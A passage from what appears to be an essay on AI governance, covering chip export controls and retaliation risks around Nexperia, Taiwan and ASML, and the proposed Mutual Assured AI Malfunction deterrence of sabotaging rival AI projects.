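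Smaller countries have even more to fear from retaliation. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in autumn 2025, Beijing blocked exports from the company's factory in China. Carmakers warned of shortages within weeks, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control.

Taiwan is in the most danger because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. A Chinese blockade would cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips and would hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones, which already have to manage largely without TSMC. Some people believe China's need for Taiwanese chips helps deter an attack. If so, each restriction that reduces that need also weakens the deterrent.

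A cut-off also gives China a stronger reason to build its own complete supply chain, which would leave the coalition with nothing to withhold. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, therefore wants to keep selling China older machines, though his company would also profit from the sales. China had already been pursuing self-sufficiency for years, and selling it more chips would probably not have ended that effort. Selling it chipmaking machines may do more to discourage the effort, because Chinese factories still buy ASML's in large numbers.

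Outsiders could also question the coalition's motives. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of compute as a chokepoint to AI alignment researchers, and says American officials and critics of China later adopted it. Beijing already regards a slowdown combined with export controls as containment. It would struggle to distinguish a supply-chain pause from the existing policy unless American companies had visibly stopped training too.

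### Sabotage and the threat of force

If denying chips works too slowly, a state might threaten to disrupt a rival's AI project directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers can already do this. A state that believed a rival was about to gain dominance through AI could respond with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack and to build large data centres away from cities.

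Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone would recognise. A state that relied on sabotage would have to act before its rival's AI became dangerous, on uncertain evidence of how close it was. The threat would be worthless if the state waited too long, so it would be tempted to strike early. The target could also mistake an accident for sabotage, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

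Sabotage may also only delay a project or drive it into hiding. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq went on to pursue a larger nuclear programme in secret. A government that expected an attack on its data centres could spread its chips over many sites or put them underground, making them harder for inspectors to find. It would also hesitate to give a rival the register of chips that a negotiated pause requires, because the rival could use it to choose targets.
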